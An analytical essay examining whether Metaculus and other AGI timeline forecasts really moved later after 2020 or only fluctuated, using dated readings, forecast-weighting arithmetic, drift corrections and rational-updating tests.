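# Did AGI forecasts really move later after 2020, or was it noise?

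## What the forecasts measure and what record of them survives

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. There is no agreed test for it, so each forecast is about a particular version of AGI. Forecasts come from surveys of researchers, from individuals who publish a date and revise it, and from platforms where anyone can enter a probability. Since 2020 the dates have mostly moved earlier, but several times they moved later (a lengthening). A chart alone does not show whether forecasters had learned something or the change was noise.

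Much of the evidence comes from two AGI questions on Metaculus, a website that collects probability forecasts from its users and scores them once the outcome is known. In *Less Noise, More Truth*, Metaculus counts its AGI question among its most cited and reports that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Neither AGI question has resolved, so that record doesn't include them.

### Two questions, two definitions

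The older one, the weak AGI question, dates from 18 January 2020; its author appears on the site as Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The word "weakly" was missing at first. An early copy, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, has the original wording, under which one system must do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation, of the type that would win the silver level of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest;
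- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admission exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play.

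The system must also be "unified", so a bundle of separate programs does not count, and the system that plays the game should be able to explain its exam answers. The question had its present title by January 2023, when the Lifeboat Foundation's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023) reposted it. A 2026 copy also lacks the limit on SAT exams in the training data, which makes that criterion easier to meet. Anyone comparing a "Metaculus AGI date" from early 2020 with a recent one should check which question each date belongs to.

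The strong AGI question opened on 23 August 2020, as Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) records. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* keeps a copy of its criteria from February 2026. Again a single unified system must meet them all:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges actively try to unmask the machine;
- control suitable robotic hardware well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions;
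- average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions across many subjects, compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt.

Neither list of criteria tests whether a system could do a job. A system could chat convincingly for two hours, answer exam questions, write short programs and assemble a model car, yet be unable to carry a project for a month or learn an employer's odd procedures. The strong criteria also accept a single demonstration each of the Turing test and the assembly, which is evidence of capability but not of the reliability an employer needs. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes a different definition from Katja Grace's survey work with thousands of AI researchers, which requires AI that can accomplish every task better or more cheaply than humans. That is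 much harder to meet, so a gap between the survey's date and a Metaculus date need not reflect a disagreement about AI.

A system could also do most office work and still fail both sets of criteria. It could fail the weak ones because nobody had tested it on an Atari game, and the strong ones because it couldn't handle physical objects. The original wording of the weak criteria accepts a confident, credible statement from the developers instead of a demonstration, but the developers would still have to choose to make one. The weak median therefore plausibly depends partly on when forecasters expect someone to test a system on *Montezuma's Revenge* or make such a statement.

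### How Metaculus computes the community median

On a Metaculus date question, each forecaster uses sliders to spread probability across possible dates instead of entering a single date. The resulting curve combines up to five bell-like (logistic) components. Metaculus pools these curves, and the community median is the date by which the pooled curve places 50% of the probability. The quartiles are the corresponding dates for 25% and 75%, so half of the pooled probability lies between them.

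The pooling favours recent forecasts. Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast of each user, numbers these from the oldest (1) to the newest ($N$), and gives forecast $i$ the weight

$$w_i \propto e^{\sqrt{i}}.$$

As a result, according to Metaculus, about $\sqrt{N}$ forecasters must enter or update a forecast to change the result substantially. The strong question had about 1,900 forecasters in 2026, so $\sqrt{N}$ was about 44. If all 1,900 forecasts still stood, the newest 44 would carry about 40% of the total weight and the newest 60 just over half. The oldest thousand together would carry less than a hundred-thousandth. In practice, the median therefore reflects the views of the couple of hundred people who entered or updated a forecast most recently.

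This leaves a lot of room for a composition effect, where the median changes because different people are forecasting, not because people have changed their minds. In an example from the Metaculus FAQ, three users forecast 80%, 60% and 20% on a yes-or-no question, so the community figure is 60%. When the user at 60% withdraws, it drops to 50%, even though the other two haven't changed their forecasts.

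Metaculus seems to have kept the square-root rule from 2020 to 2026, but it changed how it handles old forecasts. *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* announced a button that re-enters a user's existing forecast as a new one. The company expected the button to improve its aggregates, and it probably did, but a reaffirmed forecast also becomes the most recent one even though the user's opinion hasn't changed. Users can now withdraw forecasts, and the site withdraws a forecast automatically once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the user renews it or picks another setting.

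Automatic withdrawal can hardly have removed any stale forecasts from these two questions, though it would on most others. By default, a forecast expires after 10% of the question's lifetime. The weak question closes on 1 January 2200 and the strong one on 24 December 2199, so that is about 18 years, and a forecast from 2020 expires in 2038.

A "Metaculus prediction" in an older quotation may not be the community median. Until November 2024 the site also maintained an aggregate called the "Metaculus Prediction", which weighted users by a model of their skill. On questions that resolved in 2021, it scored almost the same as the community figure (a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.107 against 0.108), but the two could still give different dates on a single very long-term question. The site leaves bots out of its aggregates by default.

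On 26 October 2026, the lower quartile of Metaculus's pooled forecast for the weak question was 23 September 2026, so a quarter of the probability lay on dates that had already passed. Some of that may come from forecasts a few months old, and some from the logistic curves, whose left tails extend into the past. Some forecasters may also think that an existing system already qualifies and that the resolution will be backdated, which the original rules allow. If one assumes the event has not happened and discards the past dates, the curve's dates all move later. The headline median of September 2027 moves to roughly the 63rd percentile of the original curve, which falls before the upper quartile of November 2029.

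### What the market numbers mean

On Manifold, users bet play money on questions that other users write, and the price of a yes-or-no market works as a probability. The market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* at one point stood at 29%, and one trader bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the "unified system" requirement. But the outcome of that market depends on agreement among industry experts, not on the Metaculus rules, so its price forecasts a different event from the Metaculus weak AGI question, despite the similar name.

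For markets on a date, Manifold shows an expected value, which is a mean. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the strong question's criteria, and in April 2026 its figure was 2036.38, or about May 2036. The Metaculus median was September 2032 in March and February 2033 in June. Most of that gap could come from comparing a mean with a median rather than from disagreement. Distributions over AGI dates have long right tails, so a small chance of AGI in the 2080s makes the mean later but barely changes the median. The market also had few traders, apparently 23.

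A set of markets on successive years is more useful. *Forecasting AGI* points out that Manifold's prices can serve as an estimate of a cumulative distribution, with the median at the year in which the price passes 50%. Manifold has also hosted a market on the quality of the Metaculus definition, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* It stood at 76%, but only a handful of people traded on it, so the percentage deserves less attention than the worry behind the question, which is that a rigid model unable to create new capabilities for itself might still qualify.

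Kalshi is an exchange where traders bet dollars. A contract that costs 30 cents and pays $1 if the event happens implies a chance of about 30%, before accounting for fees and the cost of locking up money for years. Its AGI question depends on an announcement by OpenAI, so the price partly reflects what traders expect the company to claim.

The AGI Timelines Dashboard, from Goodheart Labs, combines forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi into one curve. In late May 2026 its median was 2031, with an 80% interval from 2027 to 2043. The curve is convenient but hard to interpret, because it averages forecasts of different events as well as different opinions. A daily history of the curve would help distinguish real shifts toward later dates from noise, but no downloadable version appears to be public.

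### The dated readings

The surviving record consists of scattered saved web pages, and the date stored with a page can be wrong. One copy of the strong question, with a median of 29 November 2031, is stored under a date in autumn 2025 but comes from before 22 December 2024. Metaculus lists 1,421 forecasters on it, compared with 1,437 on 22 December 2024 and 1,741 in August 2025, and the count never falls between securely dated copies. The stored date makes the median appear to move earlier after August 2025, when it stood at July 2032. The strong median was actually moving later that autumn.

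The same check flags two copies of the weak question, with 1,516 and 1,523 forecasters. Their stored dates are in 2025, but both copies must predate July 2025, when Metaculus listed 1,663 forecasters. They most likely date from late 2024, because their layout matches the December 2024 copy of the strong question. A dash in the last column of the table means that no saved page confirms the median, so that median deserves less weight.

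| Question | Date of reading | Median | Quartiles (25% – 75%) | Forecasters | Saved page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Probably late 2024 | 31 Jul 2032 | not known | not known | Metaculus |
| Strong | Before 22 Dec 2024 | 29 Nov 2031 | 2 Jun 2027 – 23 Apr 2042 | 1,421 | Metaculus |
| Strong | 22 Dec 2024 | 1 Jan 2032 | 26 Jul 2027 – 9 Apr 2043 | 1,437 | Metaculus |
| Strong | 22 Feb 2025 | 4 Apr 2030 | 10 Oct 2026 – 18 Apr 2038 | 1,499 | Metaculus |
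| Strong | 9 Aug 2025 | Jul 2032 | 28 Nov 2027 – Dec 2041 | 1,741 | Metaculus |
| Strong | 30 Oct 2025 | Jun 2033 | 13 Oct 2028 – Jun 2045 | 1,800 | Anthony's page |
| Strong | Jan 2026 | Nov 2033 | not known | not known | – |
| Strong | 26 Feb 2026 | Apr 2033 | not known | 1,800 | Longterm Wiki |
| Strong | 15 Mar 2026 | Sep 2032 | not known | 1,800 | Longterm Wiki |
| Strong | 20 Jun 2026 | Feb 2033 | 20 Mar 2029 – Jun 2041 | 1,900 | Metaculus |
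| Strong | Jul 2026 | Oct 2032 | not known | 1,900 | – |
| Strong | 26 Oct 2026 | 8 Nov 2030 | 26 Mar 2028 – Oct 2036 | 1,900 | Metaculus |
| Weak | Probably late 2024 | 12 Nov 2027 | 12 Dec 2025 – 22 Jun 2032 | 1,516 | Metaculus |
| Weak | Probably late 2024 | 21 Oct 2027 | 25 Dec 2025 – 30 Mar 2032 | 1,523 | Metaculus |
| Weak | 21 Dec 2024 | Dec 2026 | not known | not known | – |
| Weak | 18 Jul 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 28 Dec 2025 – 9 May 2030 | 1,663 | Metaculus |
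| Weak | 31 Aug 2025 | 19 Apr 2027 | 9 Jan 2026 – 5 Jun 2030 | 1,674 | Metaculus |
| Weak | 30 Oct 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 | not known | 1,700 | Anthony's page |
| Weak | Feb 2026 | Feb 2028 | not known | not known | – |
| Weak | 20 Jun 2026 | 23 Jun 2028 | 11 Nov 2026 – Mar 2032 | 1,700 | Metaculus |
| Weak | Jul 2026 | Aug 2028 | not known | 1,800 | – |
| Weak | 26 Oct 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 | 23 Sep 2026 – 1 Nov 2029 | 1,800 | Metaculus |

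*Forecaster counts from 30 October 2025 onward are rounded to the nearest hundred.*

The quartiles help show how much opinion changed when the median moved. In August 2025, the middle half of the probability on the strong question spanned fourteen years, and each year near the median held only about three to five percentage points. The median could therefore move a year later if forecasters shifted about four points from earlier dates to later ones. By October 2026 the middle half had narrowed to about eight and a half years, so a one-year move reflected a larger change of opinion than it had in 2025.

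The saved pages are a poor guide to forecasters' reasons. Metaculus lets users list "key factors" and vote on them. In the February 2026 copy, a war over Taiwan and strong US regulation of AI companies are both labeled "Earlier", while reliable agents that can work through more than 50 steps are labeled "later". These labels appear to be reversed. In the October 2025 copy, one of the best-supported factors on the weak question, with 22 votes, is a joke about an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna.

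The readings are also far apart. The strong median was April 2030 in February 2025 and July 2032 in August 2025, and we can't tell from the table whether it climbed steadily or jumped in a week. The table has no saved pages from before late 2024, so the earlier record depends on medians that people happened to quote. One of these appears in the weak AGI market on Manifold, which gives the median on the day the market was created as 18 October 2025 but doesn't give the creation date beside it.

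Metaculus should hold the full history. In February 2023 it opened an interface for downloading aggregate forecasts on more than 7,000 questions, according to an announcement in *christian's Quick takes*. In autumn 2024 it moved the community figures to a different place in that data, so scripts written before the change need adjusting. An export of the two series would fill most of the gaps in the table, but the individual forecasts would be needed to tell whether forecasters changed their minds or different people took part.

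## How to tell a real lengthening from noise

The median on an AGI question could move a year later between two readings for several reasons. Forecasters may have seen evidence that progress is slower than they thought, or merely noticed that AGI hasn't arrived yet. The series might vary by a year anyway, or a few dozen pessimists might have joined the question while everyone else left their forecasts unchanged. Arithmetic can largely separate these explanations, but the surviving data are too thin to separate them completely.

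### No-news drift

A forecaster's median date for AGI can move one year later every year without any change in their view of AI. This happens if they think AGI always has the same chance of arriving in the next year, however long it has already failed to arrive. If the rate is $\lambda$ per year, the probability that AGI is still absent after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$, which falls to one half at $t = \ln 2/\lambda$. At a rate of 0.1 that is 6.9 years, so on 1 January 2025 the median date is early December 2031. If 2025 passes without AGI, the time remaining is again 6.9 years, and the median date moves to December 2032.

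Real forecasts rarely have this shape, but a general rule covers all of them: remove the probability on dates already past, scale up what remains to 100%, and find the new median. Let $F(t)$ be the probability, on the original curve, that AGI arrives by date $t$. If it hasn't arrived by date $s$, the new median $m$ satisfies

$$\frac{F(m)-F(s)}{1-F(s)}=\frac{1}{2}, \quad\text{so}\quad F(m)=\frac{1+F(s)}{2}.$$

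If dates that have since passed held $p$ percent of the probability, the new median is the date that used to be at percentile $50 + p/2$.

An invented forecast shows the rule at work:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 12% | 20% |
| 3 | 15% | 35% |
| 4 | 15% | 50% |
| 5 | 10% | 60% |
| 6 | 8% | 68% |
| Later | 32% | 100% |

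The median starts at the end of year 4. If year 1 passes without AGI, the 8% probability assigned to that year drops out, and the median moves about five months later, to the old 54th percentile, four tenths of the way through year 5. If year 2 also passes without AGI, a total of 20% has dropped out, and the median moves another seven months, to the old 60th percentile at the end of year 5. The median is now a full year later, although the forecaster has learned only that AGI didn't arrive in those two years.

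The median drifts later at a rate of $f(s)/2f(m)$ years per year, where $f$ is the probability per year, $s$ is the current date and $m$ is the median. The drift is therefore fast when a forecaster puts a lot of probability on the next twelve months and little on the years around the median.

When only the quartiles are on record, we can still make a rough estimate of the drift. In October 2026, Metaculus put the lower quartile of the strong question 17 months ahead. If the whole 25% were spread evenly over those months, the forecast would assign about 18 percentage points of probability per year in the near term. Some of the 25% probably falls on dates already past, so the true figure is lower, perhaps 10 points. Around the median, the forecast assigns 6 or 7 points per year. These numbers give a drift of roughly 9 to 16 months per year, so one month of drift for each month that passes is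 a reasonable rule of thumb for this question.

The published median doesn't follow the rule automatically, though. A forecast made in March still assigns probability to April when October comes, unless the forecaster revises it. Some of the drift therefore appears only when users return to the question, and it can then appear all at once. A clean comparison removes the probability on dates that have already passed from both forecasts before taking the difference. If only the medians survive, one can subtract one month of drift for each month elapsed, though this may overcorrect for forecasts that nobody has revised.

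If a median stays on the same date for a year, forecasters have come to expect faster progress, because the time remaining has shrunk by a year instead of holding steady. Drift also makes a lengthening look larger than it is. 80,000 Hours reports that the strong question's 25% and 50% dates both moved two years later in the year to February 2026. For a forecaster who gives AGI the same chance of arriving each year, drift would account for one of those two years.

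### How much the strong median moves anyway

The dated readings of the strong question between August 2025 and July 2026 give six changes, over gaps of two to fourteen weeks. If weekly changes are independent, their variances add, so the typical change grows with the square root of the number of weeks. Dividing each change by the square root of its gap in weeks makes the six comparable. For readings dated only by month, the calculation below uses the 15th.

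| From | To | Weeks | Change in median (months) | Size ÷ √weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 Aug 2025 | 30 Oct 2025 | 11.7 | +11 | 3.2 |
| 30 Oct 2025 | Jan 2026 | 11.0 | +5 | 1.5 |
| Jan 2026 | 26 Feb 2026 | 6.0 | −7 | 2.9 |
| 26 Feb 2026 | 15 Mar 2026 | 2.4 | −7 | 4.5 |
| 15 Mar 2026 | 20 Jun 2026 | 13.9 | +5 | 1.3 |
| 20 Jun 2026 | Jul 2026 | 3.6 | −4 | 2.1 |

The typical change is about 2.5 months per square root of a week, based on two sensible ways to average these changes. The squared changes add up to 285 over 48.6 weeks, and $\sqrt{285/48.6}$ is 2.4. Squaring the last column, averaging and taking the root gives a higher figure, 2.8, because short gaps have more influence. Subtracting a month of drift per month first lowers the 2.4 only to 2.2.

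Six changes are too few to estimate this number precisely. If they come from a normal distribution, its 95% interval runs from about 1.8 to 6.2. Two of the seven medians also lack a saved page, but there is some indirect support for one of them, the November 2033 median listed in the table for January 2026. An undated copy of the Metaculus question shows a median of October 2033, only a month earlier. That copy has 622 comments and the one Longterm Wiki saved on 15 March 2026 has 650, so the undated copy is older.

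An estimate of ordinary volatility should exclude the episode being tested, but the first two changes are part of the 2025 lengthening. Leaving them out gives 2.3 and 2.9 instead of 2.4 and 2.8, so they barely affect the estimate.

A shift of only two or three percentage points in probability would produce the fall of seven months in 17 days, because the curve is so flat.

The median for the weak question, which has a narrower curve, moves less. For its readings from July 2025 to July 2026, the first calculation above gives 1.2 months per square root of a week, or 0.6 after subtracting a month of drift per month. The weak median moved about fifteen months later in those twelve months, so drift could explain most of the move. The strong median moved back and forth over the same year and ended three months from where it began.

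### Whether the moves persist or cancel

The square-root scaling assumes a random walk, in which every change is permanent and the next one starts from the new level. If forecasters' real opinion is instead stable, and the published median scatters around it depending on who happened to update that week, small moves cancel out. Two readings a year apart then differ by no more, on average, than two readings a few weeks apart. The six changes shouldn't be scaled in that case, and the typical change is their root mean square, 6.9 months, however far apart the readings are.

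These assumptions give very different yardsticks:

| Gap between readings | Typical change if moves persist | Typical change if moves cancel |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 5 months | 7 months |
| 13 weeks | 9 months | 7 months |
| 26 weeks | 13 months | 7 months |
| 52 weeks | 18 months | 7 months |

If moves persist, a lengthening of 20 months in half a year is about one and a half times the typical change, which is unremarkable. If moves cancel, the same lengthening is nearly three times the typical change and very unlikely to be noise. Nobody can tell from a chart whether the moves in a series persist or cancel.

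The six changes show some tendency to cancel out. Under a random walk, changes over the three long gaps should have averaged about 1.7 times those over the three short gaps. They actually averaged seven months over the long gaps and six over the short ones. The median also moved only three months in 49 weeks, while a random walk with this volatility would typically move 17. But a random walk ends that close to its starting point about one time in seven, so this is only a hint.

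Daily data would allow a proper test. Let $x_t$ be the median on day $t$, after subtracting the no-news drift. The variance ratio for a gap of $q$ days is

$$VR(q)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x_t-x_{t-q})}{q\,\operatorname{Var}(x_t-x_{t-1})}.$$

The variance ratio divides the variance of 30-day changes in a forecast by 30 times the variance of its daily changes. For a random walk, the ratio is 1. A ratio of 0.25 means that three quarters of the variance that daily moves would have built up over a month has cancelled. A ratio above 1 means that moves tend to continue in the same direction, which happens when forecasters take weeks to respond to the same news.

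The strong question had been open for a little over 2,200 days by October 2026. With that many values, the ratio has a standard error of about 0.13 for one-month gaps and 0.33 for half-year gaps if the series is a random walk. The test could therefore settle whether moves cancel within a month. For half-year gaps, a ratio of 0.3 would be decent evidence of cancelling, but a ratio of 0.7 would be compatible with either cancelling or a random walk. The median was about 50 years away in 2020, when a move of several years meant little, so it would be better to run the test on the logarithm of the time remaining, or on the recent years separately.

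The data for this test may exist. Longterm Wiki's *AGI Timelines Dashboard* has a February 2026 copy of the dashboard with a download link for each series, including both Metaculus questions. If those files contain daily values, running the test would take an afternoon.

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. AGI forecasters mostly see weak signals, such as another benchmark result or a mildly disappointing release. If they react the same way, small lengthenings after minor news should partly reverse, and moves after major news should continue.

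### What a rational forecaster's changes look like

A median date can drift predictably, but the probability of arrival by a fixed date obeys a stricter rule. Let $\pi_t$ be a forecaster's probability on day $t$ that AGI arrives by the end of 2032. If the forecaster expects this number to be lower next month, on average, they already have a reason to lower it today. A forecaster who revises by the rules of probability (a Bayesian) therefore satisfies

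$$E[\pi_{t+1}\mid \text{everything known at } t]=\pi_t.$$

A sequence with this property is a martingale. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) puts the idea more loosely, saying that good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next update. Its author then admits to a feeling about which way the next update will go.

The direction of a change in a forecast can be predictable as long as the average expected change is zero, as Joe Carlsmith explains in a May 2023 essay about people's changing estimates of AI catastrophe. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper should be 99% sure that their confidence is about to rise. The 99% chance of a one-point rise balances the 1% chance of a 99-point fall.

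He borrows a less trivial case from Katja Grace. A boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill, so the passenger's chance of dying is 8%. The passenger will probably survive, but can predict with 80% confidence that no sign will appear and the chance of dying will then rise to 10%.

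The invented forecast from earlier behaves the same way in reverse. It starts with a 50% probability of AGI by the end of year 4. There is a 92% chance that year 1 passes without AGI and the probability falls to 45.7%, and an 8% chance that AGI arrives and the probability jumps to 100%. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is still 50%. So a forecaster who keeps lowering the probability of AGI by some date may be updating correctly. The median doesn't have to balance out this way, because it isn't an average.

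There are still limits on how far a rational forecaster should expect their forecast to move. Carlsmith points out that nobody should give more than a $1/x$ chance to their probability ever growing $x$-fold. This also limits how medians should be expected to move. In October 2026 the strong question's upper quartile was October 2036, so the probability of a later arrival was 25%. For the median to reach October 2036, that 25% would have to double, so a rational forecaster with this curve should give at most a 50% chance that their median will ever get there. For the date with only 10% of the probability beyond it, the limit is 20%. The actual chances may be far lower, but these limits show that a median can move a long way within its own quartiles without anyone being irrational.

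Carlsmith's argument also applies to the news that forecasters cite for changing their estimates. In one of his examples, someone gives an 80% chance that a future model will be "scary smart", and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it is and 10% if it isn't, for a total of 42%. If the model is as impressive as expected, the estimate should rise by eight percentage points, and if it disappoints, the estimate should fall by 32. Expected news should move a forecast less than surprising news does. So a lengthening after a mediocre release makes sense only to the extent that forecasters had expected something better. Carlsmith thinks that he and others often break this rule, because a development they accepted in the abstract feels different when they see it up close. He adds that a long-awaited capability can also seem less momentous when it arrives in an ordinary week than it did from a distance.

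### Comparing movement with uncertainty

The martingale property leads to a test that doesn't require knowing what evidence the forecaster saw. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2021, define two quantities for a sequence of probabilities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes, and uncertainty is $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is largest at 50% and zero at certainty:

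$$m=\sum_t(\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)^2,\qquad r=\pi_{\text{start}}(1-\pi_{\text{start}})-\pi_{\text{end}}(1-\pi_{\text{end}}).$$

For a Bayesian, $m$ and $r$ are equal on average. Over a single period, $m-r$ simplifies to $(2\pi_t-1)(\pi_t-\pi_{t+1})$, and the second factor averages zero because $\pi$ is a martingale. Intuitively, people who change their minds a lot should end up knowing more. Someone who keeps changing their mind but stays as unsure as before is probably reacting to noise.

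Their example is the probability of two heads in two coin tosses, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0%, a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to over three thousand forecasters on nearly 300 geopolitical questions from 2011 to 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Forecasters who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. On Betfair, a sports betting exchange, price movement roughly matched the fall in uncertainty once very fast fluctuations were removed. So some excess movement among AGI forecasters wouldn't be surprising, though the geopolitical questions resolved much sooner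 than an AGI question is likely to.

The test is harder to apply to a single AGI question. In their simulations, a Bayesian who starts at 50% produces total movement above about 1.31 less than 5% of the time. Movement is the sum of squared changes, so a ten-point swing adds only 0.01, and reaching the cutoff would take 131 of them. For pooled tests, they recommend a total of at least 3. If moves in the weekly median cancel out, the typical change of 6.9 months implies a scatter of about five months around the stable level, or 1.7 points of probability. Even if fresh noise of that size arrived every day, the total would take six and a half years to reach 1.31.

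The choice of date matters too. The median date is the worst one to pick, because the forecast gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then. At 50%, the factor $2\pi_t-1$ is zero, and the test can't detect any error in the next step. A date near a quartile would be more informative.

The test doesn't work on the median itself, partly because the median isn't an expected value. Augenblick and Rabin prove that even a sequence of expected values can't fail the test without information about the spread of possible outcomes, because any sequence could come from a perfect Bayesian. Movement in the expected value must equal the fall in variance, on average, so knowing the variance sets a limit on movement. But AGI forecasts have such large variances that this limit would permit almost any path. In August 2025, Metaculus showed 2.3% of the weak question's probability on dates after 2200. That tail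 alone gives the curve a standard deviation of more than 20 years, although its middle half spans less than four and a half.

### What an open question hides

In a record that ends before AGI arrives, the forecast probability of arrival by a fixed date will tend to decline even if every forecaster was rational throughout. In the invented forecast, an 8% chance of a jump to 100% balanced the likely small fall. A record that ends before arrival includes the small falls but not the jumps that would balance them.

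This one-sided record also distorts the Augenblick–Rabin test, in a direction that depends on the date chosen. If a probability falls from 35% over quiet months, uncertainty falls by more than the movement, and the forecaster appears to underreact. If it falls from 68% toward 50% over the same months, uncertainty grows, and the same forecaster appears to overreact. Anyone running the test on an open AGI question would have to compare the result with those of simulated forecasters who also never saw AGI arrive.

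The test also can't distinguish good forecasters from merely consistent ones. Augenblick and Rabin note that someone who updates perfectly on a wrong model will pass. For example, forecasters who put far too much trust in benchmark scores would pass if they updated flawlessly on each one. Adding the final outcome to the sequence would expose many such forecasters, but for AGI there is no final outcome yet.

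### Persistence, agreement and changes of cast

A median forecast that moves later and soon returns to its starting level may still have reflected real information, because later news can reverse the move. Suppose the median follows a random walk in which every change reflects news with a permanent effect. After it moves later by one typical half-year change, it has a 32% chance of returning to its starting level at some point in the next half-year. After a move twice as large, the chance is about 5%. A rebound is therefore weak evidence against a modest lengthening and stronger evidence against a large one.

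Hindsight makes this worse because people usually date a lengthening from its lowest point to its peak, and a peak is by definition followed by a fall. Measuring between calendar dates chosen for some other reason, such as the start of each quarter, avoids building in that fall. Searching a long series for its largest lengthening causes a similar problem. In twelve separate half-years of pure noise, the chance of at least one lengthening of two standard deviations or more is about one in four.

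Agreement between series helps show that a lengthening is real if the series are at least partly independent. The two Metaculus questions probably share many of their users, and people on other platforms can see the Metaculus median. If four series are equally noisy and have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, averaging them reduces the noise by only 8%, compared with half if they were uncorrelated. Disagreement can be more useful. Between 20 June and July 2026, the strong median moved four months earlier and the weak one two months later, which suggests that changes of this size over a few weeks carry little information about AI in general.

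A couple of hundred newcomers can shift a Metaculus median without anyone changing their mind. The martingale property also fails under this composition effect, because the pooled forecast can move in a predictable direction as one group leaves and another arrives, even if every forecaster is rational. Tracking a fixed panel of users who forecast both before and after the move removes the effect, but it requires individual forecasts.

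Named forecasters offer a substitute. The chart in FutureSearch's post follows researchers who have published at least two precise forecasts with intervals, so each person is compared with their own earlier view. This removes the composition effect, but the chart rounds the forecasts to four points in time, so it can't show who moved first. The definitions are also only roughly the same, and FutureSearch concedes that its shared definition is a stretch for some of the researchers. People who publish updates may differ from people who don't. They also read each other's posts, so ten researchers moving the same way may be closer to three or four independent opinions.

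### Two senses of "genuine"

A "genuine" lengthening can mean that forecasters changed their minds or that later evidence supported the change. Either can be true without the other. Forecasters can sincerely move their dates later because they misread the evidence, and a median can move towards a date that later evidence happens to favour just because people with later forecasts joined the sample.

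A lengthening counts as a real change of belief to the extent that it meets these conditions:

1. The median is still later after removing the probability on elapsed dates.
2. What remains is at least twice the typical change for that gap. On the strong question over half a year, that means about 25 months if moves persist and 14 if they cancel. Between those two figures the answer has to wait for daily data.
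3. At least half of it is still there three months later, counting from a calendar date and not from the peak.
4. A series with mostly different participants moves later over the same months.
5. The same individuals, compared with their own earlier forecasts, have moved later too.

The thresholds are conventions, and a reader could reasonably choose stricter ones. A lengthening doesn't fail a condition just because the data to check it are missing. If there are only two readings and no individual forecasts, we can't tell whether the lengthening is real or noise.

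The second claim needs a stated reason that can be checked. If forecasters move later because they expect progress on long software tasks to slow down, later measurements of those tasks can help show whether they were right. A reason like "the vibe has shifted" can't be tested this way. The reason should also be on record before the evidence comes in, because people can find a plausible explanation for almost any lengthening afterwards. A later return to earlier dates doesn't settle the question by itself, since that change of opinion could also be mistaken. Even if forecasters are right that an obstacle is serious, their new median could still be five years too late, and we could only confirm that once AGI arrived.

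## 2020 to spring 2022: a long drift later and a sudden fall

The first large shift toward later dates is on record mainly because its reversal surprised people. In *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, Leong (2022) reported on 12 April 2022 that the Metaculus date for the first AGI had moved about six years earlier, to 2036. Greg Colbourn replied that the forecast had been 2032 in August 2020 and had moved to as late as 2047 by October 2021.

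Colbourn didn't say which question he was describing. The strong question had been open since August 2020, but he must have meant the weak one. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) gives much the same history for the weak question: 2033 in 2020, around the 2040s for the year or so before April 2022, then 2033 again after one week that month. The strong median was still 2045 on 20 April, according to a list of forecasts posted in reply to Gaensbauer's *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (2022). Colbourn is the only source for the exact peak of 2047.

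The median had already moved a long way before August 2020. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, written about a year after the fall, gives 2050 as the forecast in early 2020, when about 20 people were forecasting. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so the five people with the newest forecasts would have carried just over half the total. A handful of people could therefore have produced the eighteen-year drop to 2032.

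The best source for the months after the fall is New Savanna's *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), a blog post whose author repeatedly checked Metaculus and recorded the forecast date. Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI* and *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a write-up of a forecasting tournament, each add one reading.

| Date of reading | Weak median | Forecasters | Source |
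|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | about 20 | The Decoder |
| Aug 2020 | 2032 | not known | Leong (comment) |
| Nov 2020 | 2032 | not known | Leong (comment) |
| Oct 2021 | 2047 | not known | Leong (comment) |
| Spring 2022, before the fall | Oct 2042 | about 284 | The Decoder; count from Leong (comment) |
| About 9 Apr 2022 | 2039 | 298 | – |
| 12 Apr 2022 | 2036 | 354 | Leong |
| 19 Apr 2022 | Nov 2032 | not known | New Savanna |
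| 21 Apr 2022 | 30 Jan 2032 | not known | New Savanna |
| Jun 2022 | Oct 2028 | 497 | Transpolitica |
| 19 Jun 2022 | 9 Jan 2029 | not known | New Savanna |
| 3 Jul 2022 | 21 Mar 2029 | not known | New Savanna |
| 31 Oct 2022 | 2028 | not known | *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* |
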